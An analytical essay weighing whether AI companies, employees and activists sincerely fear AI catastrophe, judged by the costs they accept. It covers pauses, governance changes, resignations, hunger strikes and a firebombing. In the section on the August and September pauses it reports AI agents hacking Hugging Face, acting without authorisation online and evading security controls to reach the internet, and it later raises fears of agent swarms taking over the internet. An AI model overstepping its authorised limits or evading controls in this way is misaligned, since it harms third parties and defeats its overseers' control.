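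Britain's AI summit in November 2023 better supports the charge that present harms lose attention. The government focused it on the dangers of the most advanced models, and more than 100 organisations and individuals signed an open letter complaining that it had sidelined people whom AI already affects, including workers. A two-day meeting has a fixed agenda and guest list, so time spent on one subject leaves less for others. But the government may have held a summit only because it had heard that AI might cause human extinction, and nobody knows whether it would otherwise have held one on discrimination.

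Someone could test whether public alarm about extinction affected legislation by comparing how many hours committees spent on each kind of harm, and which bills advanced, before and after that alarm rose in 2023. The result would be hard to interpret because ChatGPT became popular at about the same time and made politicians more interested in every kind of AI problem.

Some proposals would serve both sides. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,770 papers on ethics with 1,780 on safety and found that researchers in both fields worried about transparency, research that others can't reproduce, and weak governance. A law that let independent inspectors examine a company's models would help both people looking for racial bias and people looking for signs that a model deceives its users. The two groups would disagree about what to test first,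 and inspectors with a small budget would have to choose.

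## Does the wish hold when acting on it is costly?

The best available evidence that people sincerely want to save the world is what they give up for that goal, though a sacrifice can also bring rewards. A company that delays a model it thinks is dangerous may lose customers to a rival but gain a reputation for caution.

### When a sacrifice is informative

Suppose that a pause costs a company *C* and earns it *R* in goodwill from customers, officials and recruits. A company that cares only about profit will pause if *R* is greater than *C*. A company that also puts a value *S* on reducing the danger will pause if *R* + *S* is greater than *C*. An outsider can tell the two companies apart only when

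*R* < *C* < *R* + *S*.

Suppose two AI companies would each gain goodwill worth $1 billion from a pause, and one of them also sincerely values the extra safety at $2 billion. Both will accept a pause that costs $500 million, only the sincere one will accept a pause that costs $2 billion, and neither will accept one that costs $4 billion. Accepting a cheap pause is therefore poor evidence of sincerity, and even a sincere company may refuse a very expensive one. Outsiders rarely know any of these figures, and companies can usually choose to pause when it costs them least.

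### OpenAI's structure and its promises

In 2019 OpenAI set up a company under its nonprofit's control to raise money, and capped the returns of its first investors at 100 times what they put in. In December 2024 it proposed to end the nonprofit's control, but it dropped that part of the plan the following May after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under the arrangement it completed in October 2025, investors' returns are no longer capped, and the nonprofit holds about 26 per cent of the company and appoints its directors.

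The nonprofit kept its legal control partly because public officials pressed for it. Delaware's attorney general also required the directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions. The nonprofit's control had already been tested in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board never said that safety was the reason, and many of the staff trusted Altman, so their revolt doesn't prove that they preferred money to the mission. But many also owned shares that they hoped to sell soon. A board can hardly use its powers if most of the staff would leave as a result.

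A smaller promise is stronger evidence against OpenAI. In July 2023 the company promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligence. It disbanded the research team in May 2024, after the team's two leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised share. The promise was specific, OpenAI had chosen the figure, and keeping it would not have required the company to stop any of its work.

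### Anthropic drops a promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped that promise. Semafor reported that the company would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, careless ones would set the pace.

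The argument may be right, but Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023. By 2026, keeping it would have meant giving up far more. Changing the policy openly was better than leaving it in place and ignoring it. Even so, competition makes it hard to stop, so a promise to stop offers little assurance if the company drops it because of competition.

That June Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter by a software developer. The newsletter called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because one company could always refuse. This is a little unfair, because if several labs each promise to slow down provided the others do, a government only has to bring them together and check that they comply. But a company that makes such an offer gives up nothing until the others accept, so the offer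 is weak evidence of its motives.

### The pauses of August and September

Both companies did stop some training later that year. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had also halted some training after its own agents took unauthorised action on the internet. In September OpenAI stopped work on its most powerful models again because one of them had got around security controls and reached the internet. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

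These decisions caused delays and probably reduced sales, but a company that cared only about profit might have made them too. OpenAI's agents had attacked another business, and politicians were asking questions. A second attack could have brought lawsuits or new laws. Customers would also be reluctant to give their passwords and files to a model that goes beyond its limits. OpenAI began releasing an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run, so the August pause did not keep it out of the market for long.

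Altman later said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, a sacrifice less closely tied to an accident. He told Fortune that it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" because of everything happening with safety, as quoted in Zee News' *It can take over the internet*. Waiting delays a large payment to investors and staff, but it also spares the company from explaining its recent accidents to new shareholders.

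### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September Amodei published an essay with that title, calling for the whole industry to slow down. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) summarised his three steps. Every frontier lab would give independent evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards that limited the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones, starting with measures such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Amodei thought even a couple of years of slower progress would help.

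He said he spoke then because models were becoming better at building their successors and because there had been a string of accidents, including some at Anthropic. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. But he did not want companies to stop training. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* quotes him as saying that pacing meant taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it.

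Anthropic committed to taking the first step whatever its rivals did, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Hassabis agreed with the direction but said the details needed work. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the full plan. Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, argued that Musk had given up nothing by writing those three words, and that neither he nor Altman had defended the idea in the days after President Trump rejected it. Competition law gave the companies a real reason for caution, as well as a convenient reason for doing nothing, since regulators may punish rivals who agree to hold back a product.

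Other executives have warned of the danger without offering to slow down. In November Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, wrote that humanity might lose control of machines that improve themselves. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out in a reply quoted by Common Dreams that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so.

Anthropic promised that evaluators could publish their findings without its editorial control, and it kept that promise until publication threatened to reveal information that rivals could use. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and reported that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, mostly because Anthropic was using AI to develop them. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz,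 in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praised the labs for letting evaluators in, but said they were not providing the full access they had promised because they had trade secrets to protect. Outsiders still learned something important they would not otherwise have known.

### A six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei went further. Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model, the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, until at least January. In the passage announcing the delay, reproduced in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei said that no accident had prompted it and that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay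 would use up nearly half of its lead.

Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were following, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller experiments continued, so the company would make up some of the lost time. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* added that Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 security flaws and withheld some new models from the public.

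This is better evidence of sincerity than the pauses earlier in the autumn, because Anthropic was not reacting to an accident. But much of the work was meant to prevent the theft of the company's models, which any business would want to do. Nobody outside Anthropic could check the original date either, as Tech Trenches stressed. The newsletter did find an earlier mention of the delay, listed among the risks to investors in the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public. Since a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, the newsletter accepted that Anthropic had probably delayed something.

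It is hard to tell from the share price whether investors saw the delay as costly. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion in November, and its shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement. But Anthropic was being added to stock indexes that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the essay.

Amodei announced a second measure, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. He wanted Congress to require every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days. If a lab trains a new model every four months, a 14-day wait would lengthen that cycle by at most about 12 per cent, and probably by less, because researchers could keep using the previous model. Safety work is exempt, and Anthropic decides what qualifies.

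Anthropic's private request was less ambitious. According to Tech Trenches, *Politico* revealed in October that the company had been promoting a draft bill in Congress. The bill would have let a court halt a model only if the Commerce Department requested it and there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden some state rules on reporting accidents. Two days after the article, a member of Anthropic's policy staff said the company would revise that provision, and Amodei wrote in November that states should be free to go further than federal law. The company may have changed its mind, or it may have retreated because the draft leaked.

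A six-week delay is far too short for people who think the problem will take many years to solve. Lifland (2026) wrote in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz objected that Amodei does not explain why he believes this or how he would find out that he was wrong. This objection matters more than the length of the delay, because a promise to stop means little unless someone can say what would make Anthropic stop.

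On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, and said OpenAI would rather never build one than lose control of it. They gave no figure for these limits and didn't say who would enforce them.

### What the employees did

Lab employees face a version of the same choice. In July 2026 many of them signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included senior executives. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved the list on 28 July, when it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous.

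Signing committed nobody to stop work, and people whose own bosses had signed ran little risk. Nearly a quarter of the signatures were anonymous. Those employees may have feared for their careers or disliked publicity, but they could not have been seeking public credit. They probably meant what they signed, though they were asking the government for help and gave up nothing themselves.

Jacob Coxon gave up more when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He left after four months at Anthropic, where employees must stay for six months before they own any of their shares, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* observed that most researchers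 who left over similar worries had stayed long enough to collect theirs. Coxon still owned OpenAI shares, which would lose value if the public and politicians acted on his warning.

Coxon's post had more than 125 million views, and he gave interviews to major newspapers and television channels. Someone who wanted fame might have thought that much attention worth two months' wait, but Coxon could not have known how widely his post would spread, and IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that at first he intended only to leave.

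Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had taken a larger known risk in 2024 by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He expected the refusal to cost him shares that made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep the shares, but his refusal is still strong evidence of his motives because he expected to lose the money when he refused.

### What Coxon said about his colleagues

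Coxon rejected the idea that the warnings were a marketing stunt. He said that executives and senior researchers softened their language for the press and expressed more fear in private. He had heard colleagues at Anthropic call the next year or two "crunch time for humanity". This behavior fits sincere belief, since people who exaggerate the danger to sell software would be expected to sound more afraid in public than in private. But this is one man's account, and he had just fallen out with the companies he was describing.

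Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him in public. Alignment means making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Hubinger wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within ten years. In the same reply, quoted in NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*, he wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". A company that wanted to look powerful and trustworthy might welcome the statement about extinction, but it would be less pleased to have its own head of alignment science admit that it had no plan yet.

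Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but that he feared what it would do later under pressure. He accused the company of irresponsibility for taking part in the race at all, which he called a "hubristic gamble" that no private company should start by itself.

### Why people keep building it

If Hubinger thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that this technology will kill everyone, why does he work for a company that is building it? Critics say that by staying, people like him prove either that they do not believe what they say or that they are behaving monstrously.

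He partly answered this himself. He thinks present models carry little risk, and that the danger would come from a superintelligence that emerged as AI systems improved themselves. On this view, he can work on today's models in good conscience and still be frightened of what the company may build next. He also said Anthropic was trying its best. Coxon described another answer he had heard there, which was that people believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves. He thought many people at OpenAI had not fully taken in what was at stake.

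Some employees say that AI is coming anyway and that leaving would change nothing. But if someone else would quickly replace a researcher and do the same work, her staying makes little difference either, so she cannot claim to be saving the world by it. She can claim only that she does no extra harm by staying in a very well-paid job.

The reply works better for people whose work would not get done without them. An alignment researcher may prevent harm by finding a dangerous flaw before release that her replacement would have missed. Pretraining researchers like Coxon make models more capable, so the objection applies more strongly to them. By leaving, Coxon acted consistently with what he believed. The objection also applies to founders, who can't say that somebody else decided to build. UNN reported that Anthropic's founders received nearly $2 billion from selling shares. Amodei had written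 in January that all of them had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. If they do, money will be a poor explanation of why they stayed, but the wish to be the people who decide would still be a good one.

An employee can therefore stay in the job and still be sincerely afraid. People commonly do dangerous work they think is necessary, but they also find reasons to keep jobs they enjoy. She could tell which she is doing by writing down in advance what would make her leave and showing it to a friend who would hold her to it.

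### Hunger strikes

Some activists, who cannot slow a lab from within and have no shares to give up, have gone on hunger strike. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter stopped eating and sat outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco to demand that the company stop racing to build dangerous AI. A few days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London, and Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi stopped after about a week because of his health. Sheremet lasted 16 days and Reichstadter about 30.

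Trazzi asked only that Hassabis say publicly that DeepMind would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading companies agreed to do the same. Anthropic made a similar conditional offer nine months later, but nothing suggests that the strikes led to it.

The hunger strikers had no product to sell, and few people would endure the pain and danger of going without food for weeks for a belief they did not hold. They wanted attention, since a hunger strike works only if people notice it, but seeking attention for a cause is different from seeking it for oneself. Their suffering is not evidence that they were right about AI, because people have starved themselves for bad causes too.

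### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. It set fire to a gate, but security staff put out the flames and nobody was hurt. Less than an hour later, the authorities say, the same man went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas who worked part-time at a pizzeria and attended a community college.

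The man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home pleaded not guilty in May to attempted murder and attempted arson, and he also faces federal charges. According to court filings described in WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026), he had written that he hated AI and warned of "impending extinction". SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House Enters Not Guilty* (2026) reported that, according to prosecutors, he carried a document that threatened Altman, named other targets and encouraged other people to continue. Before the attack, he had told the makers of a podcast that AI "would likely lead to the end of the human race".

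His lawyer, Diamond Ward, attributed what happened to "a mental health crisis and not any desire to harm". She said he had been publicly advocating peaceful measures against the danger of AI. His parents said he had recently become ill and they had been trying to get him treatment. In June the police were looking for a possible accomplice, a young woman who had telephoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026). On 8 July a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing, at which prosecutors have to show that there is enough evidence for a trial (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

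The filings describe Moreno-Gama's alleged beliefs but don't establish what caused the attack. Illness, fear of AI and other influences could have contributed, and Altman suggested that a hostile profile in the *New Yorker* that week might have played a part. He also wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified.

### Whether apocalyptic language encourages violence

In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, Abrams (2026) argues that predictions of doom make people more willing to take risks and support extreme acts, because the usual moral rules seem not to apply at the end of the world. Abrams compares the attack with the bombing campaign of Ted Kaczynski, who wanted to destroy industrial society, and with Islamic State propaganda. Abrams also mentions the Zizians, a small group linked to six deaths, whose leader came out of the rationalist community and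 adopted increasingly extreme views about AI, but acknowledges that the leader was not typical of that community.

The argument is plausible, but these examples cannot show how often such language leads to violence, because Abrams chose them from people who became violent. Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 per cent of Americans said they were living in the end times. That is roughly 100 million adults, and almost none of them attack anyone. Abrams also says that Moreno-Gama's belief about AI led him to attack Altman, but no court has established this.

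Abrams asks companies to describe the risks soberly rather than hide them. But someone who believes there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction will sound alarming however soberly she says so, and if she is right, people need to hear it. Speakers have more control over what they say next, and can tell listeners that ordinary people have lawful ways to help, without suggesting that any one person must save everybody. Some listeners will find other reasons for calm. Aleteia, a Catholic website, responded to Coxon's warning by telling readers that people should try to prevent such disasters but trust God to save them.

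Killing one executive would not stop a company with thousands of employees, or its rivals, and it would probably increase the danger by making everyone who warns about AI look like a threat. So it is not justified even by a crude use of expected value, which might seem to excuse almost any crime that slightly lowered the risk of extinction. An attacker is also an extreme case of Bostrom's unilateralist, since he acts on a judgement that nearly everyone else with the same fear has rejected. And most people think murder is wrong whatever its expected value.

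Leading figures in AI safety have long said much the same. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international ban, and critics have quoted the line against him ever since. He answered that he meant states enforcing a treaty, and that violence by individuals would be wrong and useless. PauseAI, which organises protests for an international halt, condemned the attack on Altman's home, and its rules already forbade violence.

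In November 2025, five months before the attack, another protest group, Stop AI, said that one of its founders had assaulted a colleague and renounced nonviolence. It cut ties with him and warned the police and the AI companies it was campaigning against. The warning brought the group damaging publicity and helped protect people whose work the group believes could end the world.
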